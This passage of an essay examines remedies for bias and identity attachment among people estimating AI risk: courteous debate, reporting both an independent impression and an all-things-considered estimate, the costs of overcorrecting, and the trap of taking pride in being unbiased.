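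This could help with any of the three attachments, but it may fail where people need it most. According to Herd, attention shifts away before a person has considered the unwelcome thought, so there is little to notice. Bad arguments can also be unpleasant to read. In a version that is easier to check, researchers would list the papers they decided not to read and let a colleague from the other side pick two for them to reconsider.

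Herd also suggests making it feel safe for opponents to change their minds, which addresses attachment to a community or a self-image. People could praise those who revise an estimate instead of reminding them of what they used to say. If good news about AI safety is new, people could also point that out. Violet Hour's argument suggests this would make the news easier for concerned researchers to accept.

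Herd's last proposal is to be courteous, because people who feel attacked keep arguing in their heads long after the conversation ends. The experiment in *The Fairest Test* supports this, though it wasn't about AI. Mild counterarguments weakened people's views, while vitriolic ones hardened them. One of Herd's readers objected that a respectful debate can make a dangerous idea look legitimate to bystanders. Herd answered that people can respect a person without taking a badly mistaken claim seriously. That may not satisfy someone who thinks the other side is risking everyone's life. Nobody seems to have measured how courtesy affects AI experts or their audiences.

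### Stating two numbers

Someone can also report two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that gives weight to what other people think. Reporting both is meant to reduce the influence of a community, especially through information cascades. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky suggested the term "independent impression" for the first estimate. People often call the second an "all-things-considered" view.

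*EA Concepts* uses two equally good weather forecasters to illustrate the problem. Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60%, and Max thinks it is 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two numbers and gets 70%. If Max reports only this 70%, Aaron averages it with his own 60% and ends up at 65%. Aaron's original opinion now makes up three quarters of his estimate, because half of Max's number already came from Aaron. If Max instead says "80% on my own, 70% overall", Aaron can average 60% and 80%, and both end up at 70%.

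Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that when people adjust their estimates to account for others' views, they should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any equally reliable person. If Adam says 80% and Beatrice, who is equally reliable, says 40%, both should move to 60%. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because he still finds his own reasons convincing, he counts them twice. But Lewis also recommends that people publicly report their estimates from before this adjustment, since others need them to form their own averages.

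Hinton has given two estimates of AI risk, one of more than 50% based on his own view and one of 10% to 20% that allows for the views of others. A listener who hears only the lower estimate and averages it with sceptics' opinions will count the sceptics twice. Giving both estimates would also have stopped the cascade among A, B, C and D, because B and C would have reported 50% as their own view.

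Honestly reporting their own views doesn't help people if those views have a common source. Suppose Aaron and Max both rely on an app that makes each of their estimates 20 percentage points too high. Without the app, they would have said 40% and 60% and agreed on 50%. Instead they honestly report 60% and 80% and agree on 70%. Lewis points out that averaging ten people's guesses makes the expected error about three times smaller, but this is true only if their errors are independent.

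People may also struggle to separate a number based on their own impressions from one that reflects other people's beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his own impression or as a belief he took from others. Most of what an AI researcher knows about other people's experiments raises the same problem.

The second number also depends on whose opinions a person includes, and attachment can influence that choice. A researcher whose own estimate is 40% will move to 50% after averaging with a colleague who says 60%, or to about 20% after averaging with a superforecaster who says 0.4%. A commenter on *EA Concepts* found the practice rare even among people who agreed with it. There seems to be no study of whether groups that use it make better forecasts.

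### What the remedies cost

People can correct for a bias they don't have. Someone whose evidence supports a probability of 90% will end up at 58% if they divide the odds by Herd's factor of 6.6 just in case. One blogger estimated AI risk from a list of 11 claims, then lowered the result to 3.38% by applying several Bayes factors for biases and for considerations the model had left out. A year later, the blogger called this adjustment "completely wrong" and thought it had made the estimate more than ten times too low.

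Herd warns that reading about bias can make people underconfident. Two of Herd's readers had learned from a quiz or their own forecasts that they were already underconfident. A reply to *In defence of epistemic modesty* contrasts Lewis, who worries more about arrogance, with Yudkowsky, who thinks people overcorrect too easily. Lewis and Yudkowsky could both be right about different people.

The remedies also take time that a researcher could spend learning about AI. Training is especially slow because it requires a lot of practice, clear measures of success, and feedback. Forecasts of catastrophe offer little of these, and practice on easier questions may not transfer to them. For example, weather forecasters are rarely certain about the weather, but they often said they were 100% confident in their answers to general knowledge questions.

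Finally, weaker attachments could make it harder to keep working. Research on a difficult theory can take ten years, and someone who reconsiders every month whether it is worthwhile may never finish. The writer James Clear argues that incentives can start a habit but identity sustains it, which is almost the opposite of Graham's advice. Stating two numbers partly solves this problem, because a researcher can pursue a project that looks promising on their own view and still use the overall view when advising a government. One effective altruist thought people might be more motivated when working from their own view. Working this way would also spread a community's efforts over more possibilities than following a single consensus would.

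### Pride in being unbiased

Graham exempts identifying as a scientist from his rule, because being a scientist doesn't commit anyone to a particular belief. He compares it to putting a sign in a cupboard saying that it must be kept empty. Galef goes further and encourages people to identify as scouts, who want to find out what is true rather than defend a position.

Taking pride in being unbiased can become one more identity to defend. It gives people a reason not to find their own biases, and lets them dismiss opponents as people who haven't examined theirs. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* notes that people usually think they are free of biases, which makes biases hard to correct. The researchers therefore led students to make an error before teaching them how to avoid it. In the Stanford study of partisanship, bias was largest among people who were most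 confident that their own side was unbiased.

Encouraging people to value accuracy doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In one experiment, researchers presented accuracy to conservatives as part of their identity. Participants then said they valued accuracy more, but they became no better at judging headlines.

Galef's idea may still work if scouts take pride in catching their own mistakes rather than in having none, since they would then welcome evidence of their own bias. Researchers could test this by showing people who see themselves as scouts a poor score on a bias test, telling half of them that the score is theirs and the other half that it is a stranger's. If those who think the score is theirs find more faults in the test, they are defending an identity.
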